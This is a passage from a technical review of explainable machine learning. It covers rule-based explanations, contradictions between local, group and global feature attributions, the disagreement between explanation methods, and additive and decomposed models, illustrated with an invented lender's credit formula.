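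| Up to one extra condition | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Up to two extra conditions | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Their online tool first looked for a rule with a support above 10. If there was none, it accepted one above 5, and otherwise it told the user that the case was an outlier. That seems better than giving an unusual applicant a rule based on two or three people.

The rule with 700 supporting cases came from this entry. Its two conditions were an external risk score below 63 and a balance above 73% of the limit on credit cards and similar accounts. The model rated all 700 people high-risk, which doesn't mean they all defaulted. The tool also showed users the past cases most similar to their own. In one published example, one of the five people listed had repaid despite the model's high-risk prediction.

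### Allowing some exceptions

If a rule must hold for every case that fits it, one exception rules it out, so the rules that remain can be long or fit few cases. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, therefore allow a few exceptions, as long as the rule holds for at least a fraction q of the cases that fit it. With q = 0.85, each fitting case with the same outcome adds 0.15 to a total, each exception subtracts 0.85, and the total must not fall below zero.

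They used the same FICO data and allowed up to four conditions. On samples of 1,000 people, average support rose from 30 to 156 when they lowered the requirement from 100% to 85%. The search also slowed from under two minutes per rule to about 40, because it had to consider every possible exception. With 4,000 people or more, it didn't finish within two hours.

To speed it up, Peng and colleagues solve 40 small problems, each with 100 people and a quarter of the available conditions, and keep the best rule. They favour conditions that are more common among people with the same outcome. The faster method takes about four seconds even with 10,000 people. At that size, average support was 962, compared with 22 for strict rules. However, its rules held for only 77% of the people who fitted them, short of the 85% target.

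*An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support*, the 2025 journal version of this work, illustrates the gain with one applicant. The strict rule had a support of 88, while the relaxed one had a support of 2,114 and held for 82% of those cases, leaving about 380 exceptions. The paper calls this acceptable for credit decisions. A bank employee looking for a general pattern might agree, but a refused applicant could reasonably ask why the rule didn't apply to those 380 people.

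The journal version also describes the outcomes in its data as people's actual repayment records, not a model's predictions. Its rules therefore summarise who repaid and don't explain any model. Its supports are hard to compare with Rudin and Shaposhnik's because repayment is less regular than a model's output.

A percentage like 82% means little unless you know how common the outcome is. On a Taiwanese dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, the faster method's rules held for 70% of the people who fitted them, but 78% of all customers had the same outcome. A "rule" with no conditions, which fits everyone, would score 78% for those customers and 22% for the rest. That averages about 65%, only slightly below the 70% that the actual rules achieved.

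### What a record without exceptions proves

Even a strict rule is guaranteed to hold only for past cases. Suppose the lender's records happen to include an approved private home owner with growth of 0.2, a refused private applicant with growth of 0.25 who doesn't own a home, and no approved private applicant with growth above 0.2. The search could then explain the refusal with the rule "private, with growth of at least 0.25". The rule has no exceptions in the records, but the next private home owner with growth of 0.3 will get a loan.

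More supporting cases make such surprises less likely. If a fraction r of all people who fit a rule are exceptions, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest exception rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level:

| Past cases without an exception | Highest plausible exception rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 700 | 0.4% |

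So the rule with 700 cases could still fail for about one person in 230. This bound is optimistic because the search picked the rule for having no exceptions in those cases. A lender can correct for this by finding the rule in one part of its records and counting exceptions in the rest. The bound also assumes that future applicants resemble past ones.

Peng and colleagues found strict rules, which had no exceptions in samples of 1,000 people, and then checked them on all of the roughly 10,000 people in the FICO data. There, the rules held for only about 79% of the people who fitted them. With samples of 100 people, the figure was 71%. Some of this drop probably comes from using repayment records, and rules about a model's own predictions might hold more often. But a large drop is not surprising, because the average strict rule found in a sample of 1,000 people had only 30 supporting cases.

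Someone who can run the model can search for counterexamples instead of waiting for a real applicant to provide one. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) starts with a candidate rule and searches for invented cases that fit it but get the opposite decision. If the search finds any, the method adds conditions that exclude them and tries again. For the rule "private, with growth of at least 0.25", it could find the home owner with a growth of 0.3 before that person applied. The search may miss a counterexample, so the final rule isn't guaranteed to hold for every case. It might also find combinations of features that no real applicant could have, and the method would then add unnecessary conditions to exclude them.

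Another approach is to build the guarantee into the model, as Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024) do in *DISCRET*, a system that predicts how much a treatment would help a particular person. It generates a rule for the person, finds the past cases that fit the rule and calculates the prediction from those cases alone. Two people with the same rule must therefore get the same prediction. This guarantees consistency but not sufficiency, because someone else who fits the rule may receive a different rule and a different prediction. Wu and colleagues report that the system is slightly less accurate than the best opaque models.

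### Rules that name the wrong features

A rule can hold for every case and still name a feature the model never uses. Suppose every applicant from one district so far has been a private individual with fast-growing debt. "Lives in that district" would then be a short rule with no exceptions, even though the lender's formula doesn't use addresses. Rudin and Shaposhnik give an example from criminal justice. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule about race could summarise the predictions of a model that doesn't use race directly. They accuse the news organisation ProPublica of making this mistake in its 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending. But ProPublica's best-known finding was that the system's error rates differed between Black and white defendants, which can happen whether or not a model uses race.

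An analyst can't tell from the records alone whether the model uses a feature. An analyst who can run the model can change the applicant's district, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. The lender's model would give the same score.

Applicants can also misread a correct rule as advice. Meeting the rule's conditions is enough for a refusal, but avoiding them does not guarantee approval. For example, the lender refuses a private applicant who owns no home and whose borrowing grew by one unit. "Private, with growth above a third of a unit" is a reason with 100% sufficiency for this refusal. But if the applicant's growth fell to 0.2, the lender would still refuse, because private applicants without a home need growth below −1/3. Rudin and Shaposhnik suggest searching for a second rule that describes people with the opposite outcome. For this applicant, that rule would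 be "private, with growth below −1/3", because the lender approves everyone who meets it.

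## Why the levels contradict each other

Suppose the lender publishes a report that ranks applicant type as tied for first among its model's features, then sends applicant A, the business with a home owner behind it, a letter that gives applicant type no points. Both documents can be correct. The lender may have summarised its local results in a way that breaks the link between the levels, compared A with a different set of applicants, or used a different method for each document. It may also have used a rough estimate because the exact answer takes too long to compute. An analyst can usually tell these causes apart by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the contradiction goes away.

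### Maximums and averages

Harel and colleagues start from the value of a set of features, v(S), which could be how much knowing those features improves a prediction. They set two requirements for agreement in sum:

1. The global value of every set is the average of its values in single cases.
2. The global importance of every feature is the average of its importance in single cases.

They prove that these requirements clash with a score called marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), which is the most that a feature f adds to any set of other features:

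MCI(f) = max over S of [ v(S ∪ {f}) − v(S) ]

MCI would suit a scientist looking for every gene connected to a disease, because a gene keeps its full score even if another gene carries the same information. A score averaged over sets of genes would split the credit between the two.

An example with two equally likely cases and two features, f and g, is enough to prove that the levels can contradict each other. In case 1, the features carry the same information, so either one alone is as useful as both together. In case 2, neither feature is useful without the other.

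| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average of the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of f alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value of g alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value of f and g together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most that f adds | 1 (on its own) | 1 (after g) | 0.5 (on its own or after g) |

The importance of f is 1 in both cases, so the second requirement makes its global importance 1. But the first requirement fixes the global values in the last column, where f adds at most 0.5, so the two requirements cannot both be met.

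The levels contradict each other because of when the maximum is taken. f makes its largest contribution at a different point in each case, so averaging the values before taking the maximum combines each case's largest value with lower values from other cases. The average of the local scores can therefore be higher than the global score but never lower.

Signed Shapley values don't have this problem. With two features, the Shapley value of f is the average of what f adds on its own and what it adds after g. That is (1 + 0)/2 in case 1, (0 + 1)/2 in case 2 and (0.5 + 0.5)/2 on the averaged values, which all equal 0.5. The calculation is linear, meaning that it only adds and subtracts values with fixed weights, so the analyst gets the same result by averaging before or after it.

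Taking absolute values makes the levels contradict each other again. Across all the lender's applicants, borrowing growth's contributions average 0, but their absolute values average 1.20. Rankings and top-three lists aren't linear either, so the feature that ranks first in most cases may not rank first for the whole model.

An analyst can test for this cause by averaging the same local values again with their plus and minus signs kept. If the result matches the signed global figure, the summary caused the contradiction.

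Harel and colleagues found a second conflict, between explaining a model and explaining the data it learned from. Suppose yearly and monthly income contain the same information and fully determine who repays. One model uses only yearly income, another uses only monthly income, and both predict perfectly. SHAP assigns zero importance to monthly income in the first model and to yearly income in the second. If a feature's importance in the data had to match its importance in every perfect model, both features would get 0, even though they fully determine repayment. A global ranking of what predicts repayment in the world may therefore differ from the local explanations of one model.

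### A different comparison

A's score is 4 whatever the lender compares it with, but A's Shapley values depend heavily on the reference population:

| A compared with | Borrowing growth | Applicant type | Home ownership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Business applicants | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Home owners | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Applicant B alone | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

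Each row is correct but compares A with a different reference population. Applicant type contributes nothing in the second row because A is being compared only with other businesses. In the last row it accounts for the whole difference because B, the private home owner, differs from A only in applicant type. The totals vary because they are the difference between A's score and the average score of the reference population, which is 0 for all applicants, 0 for businesses, 1 for home owners and −2 for B.

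This explains the lender's two documents. The published report compared everyone with all applicants, and the letter compared A only with businesses. The mean absolute values show the same break between the group and global levels:

| Reference population | Borrowing growth | Applicant type | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Only applicants of the same type | 2.39 | 0 | 1.00 |

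The second row applies to both businesses and private applicants, so no weighting of the two groups can reproduce the global values of 1.20, 1.20 and 1.00. A reader would learn that applicant type is tied for most important in the whole model but irrelevant within each group.

An exact zero for the feature that defines a group is a good clue that the reference population has changed. The total is a less reliable clue, since it is 4 in both of the first two rows of A's table. The surest test is to recompute the local values with the global explanation's reference population. If the lender does this, the mean absolute values are 1.20, 1.20 and 1.00 in each group, and they average to the global values. But the values for businesses then depend partly on how the model treats private applicants, which someone explaining the group may not want.

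In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that dependence on the reference is correct behaviour. They consider it a fault only if analysts leave out which reference they used or present the result as the only right one. By that standard, the lender's letter is at fault if it tells A only that applicant type contributed nothing.

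Even with the same population, two analysts can fill in the unknown features differently. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants pay property tax, but the formula ignores it. Every home owner pays this tax and nobody else does. If the analyst draws unknown values from all applicants, A gets 1 point for the house and 0 for the tax. If the analyst draws them only from applicants who match A on the known features, the tax reveals whether A owns a home, so each feature gets 0.5. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the results of the two methods can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated. They recommend using the first method by default for tabular data, and discussing the second where features are meaningfully connected. Credit for a feature that doesn't affect the model's output is a sign of this cause.

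Comparisons between groups can also contradict each other. In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) looked for a short list of changes that turns members of one group into members of another, such as the changes in gene activity that separate two types of cell. If an analyst searches each pair of groups separately, the changes from group 1 to group 2 may not be the reverse of those from group 2 to group 1, and going from group 1 to group 3 directly may give a different list from going through group 2. Plumb and colleagues prevent both problems by describing every group relative to one reference group and deriving all other comparisons from those descriptions. A derived list can be longer than one found directly because it combines the changes for two groups.

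### Answers that are hard to compute

Some contradictions arise because analysts compute the explanation at one level exactly and estimate it at another. Whether a single decision is easier to explain than the whole model depends on the kind of model.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a local sufficient reason as a set of features that, once fixed at the applicant's values, guarantees the output whatever the other features are. For A, growth and type are enough, because A gets the loan with or without the house. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is enough for every possible case. For the lender, that set must include all three features, since home ownership decides the outcome for anyone whose borrowing didn't change.

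The difficulty of finding the smallest such set varies as follows:

| Model | For one decision | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Decision tree | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast |
| Neural network | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

"Fast" means the running time grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means no algorithm is fast on every model of that kind unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

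To explain a single decision by a linear formula, the analyst can multiply each feature's value by its weight, sort the results and keep features, starting with the largest result, until the rest can't reverse the decision. To explain the whole formula, the analyst must rule out every combination of values that would let a neglected feature change the decision. Bassan and his co-authors show that this is as hard as the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

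Trees reverse the order because one decision can have many minimal reasons, while the whole model has exactly one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria, and an applicant meets all 20. Any 10 of the criteria are a minimal reason for the approval, so there are 184,756 minimal reasons. One program might return the first 10 criteria and another the last 10, and both would be correct even though their answers don't overlap. The only global reason is the full set of 20 criteria. An analyst can find it by testing whether each criterion can be dropped, in any order, and each test is fast for trees.

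The same paper proves a link between the levels that can expose mistakes in global explanations. If changing some set of features can reverse a single decision, every global sufficient reason must contain at least one of those features. For example, a home owner with no change in borrowing gets the loan but would be refused without the home. That change leaves growth and type the same, so any claim that those two features are a global sufficient reason for the lender's decisions must be wrong.

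*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the guarantee, so that a reason only has to preserve the output with a chosen probability. The global version averages this probability over all cases. The paper proves that, for any model and a fixed dataset, an analyst can quickly find a global reason from which no feature can be dropped. Finding a local one remains NP-hard for neural networks and for combinations of many decision trees.

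The levels differ because adding a feature to a reason can lower the share of applicants with the same outcome for a single decision, but can never lower the average over all applicants. Suppose a business that owns no home and whose borrowing grew by one unit gets the loan. With nothing fixed, 50% of the lender's applicants have the same outcome. Fixing "owns no home" lowers this to 37%, because the missing home counts against the applicant. But fixing home ownership raises the share from 50% to 53% when averaged over all applicants. So if no single feature can be removed from a global reason, no larger group of features can be removed either, and the analyst can safely stop. For a single decision, removing two features might work even though removing either one alone doesn't.

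However, there can now be more than one global reason. If the lender required a probability of only 53%, home ownership alone would qualify, and so would growth and type together. The guarantee also covers only the dataset. Hardly any two applicants have exactly the same borrowing growth, so growth alone would seem to determine every decision in a list of past applicants unless the analyst rounded the growth figures first.

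Analysts often settle for sampling. Suppose the lender estimates A's Shapley values by comparing A with 10 randomly chosen applicants. The estimate for borrowing growth, whose true value is 1.5, is typically off by about 0.8 points, so home ownership could easily rank above it. With 1,000 applicants, the typical error is about 0.08. Errors in single cases partly cancel in a signed average, so the global figure can be accurate while many of the local ones are wrong. A mean absolute value tends to be too high because the errors don't cancel in it.

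Sampling error is the easiest cause to recognise because the results change when the analyst repeats the calculation, and the contradiction shrinks as the sample grows.

### Methods that disagree about the same case

When a global explanation and a local one come from different methods, the difference in method alone may cause the contradiction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one showing bankruptcy as a factor for the refusal and the other as a factor against it. All but one of the 25 thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so the paper's measures of disagreement use only rankings and signs.

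Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same position to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. When LIME and SHAP scored patches of photographs, they largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The rankings from two other methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

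Sampling error can't explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers took more samples until the results stopped changing. For the defendants, who were described by only seven features, they computed the Shapley values exactly. Disagreement tended to be greater with more features and more complex models. The researchers suggest that complex models are harder to approximate. Another likely reason is that complex models contain more interactions, which the methods divide differently among the features.

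Sometimes the methods measure different things. Consider a business whose borrowing shrank by one unit. A method that reports slopes gives borrowing growth +3, because one more unit would raise the score by 3 points. The Shapley value for borrowing growth is −1.5, because the low growth pulled the score down compared with other applicants. A reader who compared only the signs would see a contradiction like the one about bankruptcy.

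In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and a simpler method based on slopes in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because people who keep only the explanations they expected will never discover that the model does something unexpected.

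The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners either used a personal rule of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, comes from 14 people. Seven had rules of thumb, five had no answer and two used a measure such as fidelity. The study shows that the problem is common among people who use these tools, but 14 answers are too few to show how the profession as a whole deals with it.

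*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control, and trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This may make a model easier to explain, but agreement isn't evidence of fidelity. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that methods that agree can all be wrong, and that a single method can give conflicting explanations when the analyst changes its settings.

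Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same reference and treat missing features the same way. Otherwise, in their view, it reflects the analyst's choices. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations, reports the opposite view, that disagreements give important insight into how a model behaves.

The lender example shows that the stricter position goes too far. A's value for borrowing growth rises from 1.5 to 3 when the reference population changes from all applicants to businesses. Growth has the same distribution in both populations, so the value would have stayed the same if the formula only added up separate effects. The rise therefore reveals an interaction between growth and type, which is a fact about the model. The analyst can conclude this only because nothing else changed. If the method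 had also changed, the cause would have been unclear.

Running two explanation methods on the same single case is an easy way to detect a conflict between them. If they disagree, the analyst should resolve the disagreement before comparing levels.

### A measured gap between groups and the whole

Few studies measure how far one method's results differ between levels. Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) do so for *FLEX*, a method that scores features by how often they change in counterfactuals. If weather changes in 3 of the 10 counterfactuals for an accident, its local score is 0.3. The group and global scores are simple averages of the local ones, so summarizing them can't cause a contradiction here.

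Keshtmand and colleagues trained a model on 12,316 traffic accidents in Addis Ababa and asked what would have turned severe accidents into minor ones. They used 200 severe accidents to calculate global scores for how much each feature mattered. Driver experience scored highest at 0.34 and road surface lowest at 0.10. They then scored nine features within small groups of similar accidents. The correlation with the global scores was 0.35 for a group with very experienced drivers and 0.50 for one with drivers who had less than a year's experience. Weather ranked first in a group of accidents in the rain but sixth globally.

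The correlations are weak evidence for the researchers' plausible conclusion that global patterns may not carry over to every part of the data, because each group contained only five accidents. Local scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 for most features, so an average of five is typically off by about 0.1, while the nine global scores differ by only 0.24 from highest to lowest. A rough calculation from these published figures suggests that even the average scores of five accidents picked at random from the whole dataset would typically have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the global scores, which is not far above the measured 0.35 and 0.50.

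An analyst can check this by drawing many random groups of the same size and computing the correlation for each. If the real group's correlation is lower than nearly all the random ones, the group probably differs from the whole. Larger groups would make the test more sensitive.

### When a mismatch is an error and when it is information

Herbinger and colleagues use the word "disagreement" only for explanations at the same level. Their definitions show that local and global explanations measure different quantities. A local effect is the change in one score, in points. A global importance is either how much of the variation in scores depends on a feature, in squared points, or how much accuracy the model loses without that feature. There is no reason to expect these quantities to be equal, or even to rank features in the same order.

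But the answers to different questions can still be connected, as one of Herbinger and colleagues' own theorems shows. A feature's full effect on each score includes its interactions, while its pure effect leaves them out. The theorem assumes that the features are independent and measures importance as a share of the variation in scores. Under these conditions, the average squared gap between the full and pure effects, added up over all features, equals the difference between the full and pure global importances.

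For the lender's borrowing growth, the average squared gap is 9. Globally, the scores have a variance of 10, which falls to 1 if growth is unknown, so the full importance is 9. Growth alone explains none of the variation, so the pure importance is 0. The difference between full and pure importance equals the average squared gap, as the theorem requires. If an analyst's figures for the lender violated this equality by more than sampling error, at least one of them would be wrong.

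A mismatch between levels is an error when it breaks a rule the explanations must satisfy. Signed Shapley values must average to the global figure computed from the same reference population. A counterfactual for one person must change at least one feature in every global sufficient reason. But no rule requires a feature to have the same rank or sign in every case.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a short protocol for investigating two methods that disagree. Adapted to two levels, it could look like this:

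1. Check that both explanations describe the same version of the model, the same output and the same features. One may explain the score and the other the decision. The version matters because in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), 76.8% of pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three features.
2. Use the same method, the same reference population and the same way of filling in unknown features at both levels.
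3. Increase the samples until the results stop changing.
4. Average the signed local results over the cases that the global explanation covers, and compare the two.

For a linear method such as Shapley values, if the averages still differ after the fourth step, there is a mistake in the calculation. If the averages match but the rankings or signs differ from case to case, the model does treat those cases differently.

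The second step is enough to resolve the contradiction between the lender's report and its letter. When A is compared with all applicants, A gets 1.5 points for applicant type instead of zero. Other differences remain after all four steps. Growth in borrowing still adds 1.5 points to A's score and takes 1.5 from B's, and home ownership still ranks above growth for an applicant whose borrowing grew by only a fifth of a unit. The lender should report these differences, because an applicant deciding whether to borrow more needs to know whether growth raises or lowers their score.

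## Building all levels together so that they agree

The lender had to trace the contradiction between its report and its letter back through every setting it had used. It could avoid much of that work by deriving all its explanations from one source. There are four main ways to do this:

| Approach | What links the levels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model people can read | The same curves describe the whole model and each case | Some patterns in the data don't fit the form |
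| Split an opaque model into separate effects | Global curves and Shapley values use the same effects | The number of effects grows very quickly |
| Fit the explanations of all cases together | A penalty pulls them towards each other | They can become alike without being true |
| Merge local rules upwards, or search for all counterfactuals with one formula | General rules grow out of local ones, and group members share a direction of change | General rules have exceptions, and separate searches can still disagree |

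### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) is a sum of one curve per feature:

score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

The curves are a complete explanation of the whole model. To explain one applicant's score, a caseworker reads each curve at the applicant's value, and the readings add up to the score. Group averages come from the same readings, so the totals agree at all three levels. The ranking of features can still differ between applicants, since someone with an extreme income gets an extreme reading from the income curve.

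The lender's formula, F = 3·X1·X2 + X3, doesn't have this form, because the effect of borrowing growth depends on applicant type. The closest additive model is X3 alone, which accounts for a tenth of the variation in the scores. Its explanations would all agree that borrowing growth has no effect. They would be true if the lender replaced its formula with this model, which would change 37% of its decisions, but false if the lender kept its formula and used the additive model only to explain it.

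The usual remedy is to add a surface for each important pair of features, which turns a GAM into a GA²M. One surface for growth and type would reproduce the lender's formula exactly. Developers still have to decide how to divide effects between curves and surfaces, because different divisions can give every applicant the same score. For example, the lender could rewrite 3·X1·X2 as −3·X1 + 3·X1·(X2 + 1). The curve for growth would then fall by 3 points per unit of growth, and the surface would add 6 points per unit for businesses and nothing for private applicants. A manager looking only at the curve would conclude that growth counts against everyone. A common convention prevents this by requiring each surface to average zero along both of its features.

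Readers may also have many surfaces to study, because there can be one for every pair of features. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces in current GA²Ms are often too irregular for anyone to interpret or compare with expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA²Ms.

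Using a generalised additive model (GAM) instead of a neural network seems to reduce accuracy only modestly on tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets, and found neither consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though their advantage had narrowed over time. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate.

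In November 2026, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues published a larger direct comparison, *Rethinking GA2Ms*, which tested a new GA²M on 300 tabular datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. On 22 datasets, they also removed a whole region of cases from the training data and tested the model on that region. Its R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model predicts, fell by 0.25 less on average than that of LightGBM, a widely used tree-based model. Two of the datasets account for much of that average. The median difference was 0.12, and LightGBM's R² fell less on four datasets.

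Dimitriadis and colleagues noticed that some of their surfaces bend sharply where there are no data. The surface describes what the model would do there, but a reader could easily mistake the bend for a pattern the model learned from real cases.

### A readable model for home-equity loans

In 2018, FICO held a public challenge that asked for explanations of a whole credit model and of its single predictions. The entry in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, which won the company's recognition award, was a readable model in place of a black box. It works in four steps:

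1. Turn each of the 23 features into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an external risk score is below 64, and assign points to the answers.
2. Sort the features into ten subscales of one to four related features, such as those about the length of the credit history.
3. Add up the points in each subscale and convert the total into a probability of default.
4. Multiply the ten probabilities by their weights, add them up and convert the result into a final probability.

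An applicant with an external risk score of 33 gets 1.799 points towards default, one with 64 to 70 gets 1.017, and one with 81 or more gets −1.094. The training procedure forces the points to fall as the score rises, because lenders can't easily defend a model that penalises people for a better record.

For one demonstration applicant with a 95.2% risk of default, the subscale for missed payments contributed 1.973 and the one for length of credit history 1.947. The tool then listed four factors. Two concerned missed payments, and the other two were that the average age of the applicant's accounts was "48 or less" and "69 or less" months. The last two are thresholds for the same feature, so the applicant received only three distinct reasons.

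The points are the same for everyone, but they change the risk by different amounts because step 3 converts each subscale's total, t, into a probability using an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). One extra point raises the subscale's probability from 50% to 73% if the total was 0, but only from 95% to 98% if it was 3. A caseworker's explanation is therefore more reliable if it uses points rather than percentages.

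The model was at least as accurate as the black boxes in the test. The table gives the share of correct predictions, first with the original features and then with the yes-or-no questions:

| Model | Original features | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| The same without subscales | – | 73.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |
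| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the questions, which helped every model. The lead over XGBoost is smaller than the typical variation between test samples, which is about 2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues, who described the entry in 2018, expected most methods to perform about equally on data like these, where every feature is already meaningful. The result is good evidence that a lender with such data doesn't need a black box, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of data.

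However, this model could not reproduce the invented lender's policy, because points for borrowing growth move the final risk in the same direction for every applicant. To make growth help businesses and hurt private applicants, a developer would have to notice the interaction and create a combined feature by hand.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a company may have commercial reasons not to publish its "secret sauce", and weren't sure that their entry served FICO's needs as much as those of its customers.

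### Splitting an existing model into effects

If a lender wants to keep its opaque model, it can rewrite the model's output as a sum of effects. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use

score = m₀ + Σ mₖ(xₖ) + Σ mⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

where m₀ is a constant, mₖ is the effect of one feature alone, mⱼₖ is the extra effect of a pair, and so on up to all features together. They choose a rule for dividing the output that leaves only one possible answer. It starts from v(S), the average score that Shapley values also use when only the features in S are known. The effect of a pair is what remains after subtracting the parts that each feature explains alone:

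m₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For applicant A, the business with a home owner behind it, the effect of growth and type as a pair is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3, the same as their SHAP interaction value.

Both of the usual explanations follow from these effects:

partial dependence plot for feature k = m₀ + mₖ

Shapley value of feature k = mₖ + ½ × (its pair effects) + ⅓ × (its three-way effects) + …

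The lender's flat plot for borrowing growth and A's Shapley value of 1.5 thus come from the same two numbers, 0 for growth alone and 3 for the pair. The pair surface also gives the group-level explanation, with a line that rises by 3 points per unit for "business" and one that falls by 3 for "private".

The effects can also show that a Shapley value is misleading. In an example from Hiabu and colleagues, the output is x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.3. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the Shapley value of the first feature is 0, the sum of +0.4 from the feature alone and −0.4 from its half of the pair effect. Someone who saw only the 0 would think the feature played no part.

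On bike-rental data, the full list of effects showed that whether it was a working day had no effect on its own but changed the effect of the hour. On working days, more people rented bikes in the morning and fewer around noon. A three-way effect showed that hour and temperature interacted more strongly on days off.

An analyst can also delete effects from a model. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries in which men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, each hour added 1 unit of pay, and men received 20 more units for being men. Retraining the model without the feature for sex left the predicted gap at about 30, because the model could infer sex from working hours. Removing every effect that involved sex from the original model reduced the gap to about 11, close to the 10 units that come from the difference in hours. This method works only if the analyst is right about what causes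 what, which is usually uncertain in real data.

The main drawback is the length of the explanation. With 20 features and interactions among up to three of them, there are 1,350 possible effects. Hiabu and colleagues can compute the effects exactly for models that add up many shallow decision trees, because each tree uses only a few features. For most other models with many features, the full calculation isn't feasible.

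The method also inherits a fault from Shapley values, because it averages over combinations of feature values that may never occur. In the earlier model X1·(1 − 4·X2²), the effects for the case (1, 0) are −1 for X1 alone and +2 for the pair. The Shapley value of X1 is 0 because it adds half of the pair's effect to the effect of X1 alone. The levels agree exactly, but the global curve for X1 slopes the wrong way for every case that occurs in practice.

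A later paper, *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024), describes three versions of such decompositions, which differ in how they treat the distribution of the features, and shows which common explanation methods belong to each. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) computes plots, Shapley values and the full list of effects together for tree models. It also shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular shortcut for Shapley values, can converge to the wrong value however much data the analyst has. If a lender used this shortcut for its letters and ordinary plots for its report, the two could therefore disagree, and more data wouldn't fix the problem.

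### Fitting a tree of explanations

MAME, the method in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, gives each case i its own linear formula with coefficients θᵢ and fits all the formulas at once. It minimises

Σᵢ [ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z) · ( f(z) − g(z)·θᵢ )² + αᵢ · ‖θᵢ‖₁ ] + β · Σ_{i<j} wᵢⱼ · ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

The first term measures fidelity. It adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the opaque model f and the formula over variants z of case xᵢ, where g(z) describes the variant's features. As in LIME, the weights ψ shrink as variants become less similar to the case. The second term keeps the formulas sparse by penalizing the size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. The third term penalizes differences between the explanations of linked cases. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how strongly two cases are linked, and β sets the overall strength of the penalty.

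When β is 0, differences between explanations are not penalized, so each case keeps its own LIME explanation. As β rises, the explanations of linked cases move closer together. When two explanations coincide, MAME groups their cases, and further increases in β merge the groups until a single explanation covers all cases. The result is a tree with local explanations at the bottom and a global one at the top.

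Two of the lender's applicants show what this penalty can do. The true slope for borrowing growth is 3 for A and −3 for B, the private home owner. Suppose A and B are linked with a weight of 1, and the fidelity term for each is the squared distance from the true slope. MAME then chooses slopes a and b to minimise

(a − 3)² + (b + 3)² + β·|a − b|

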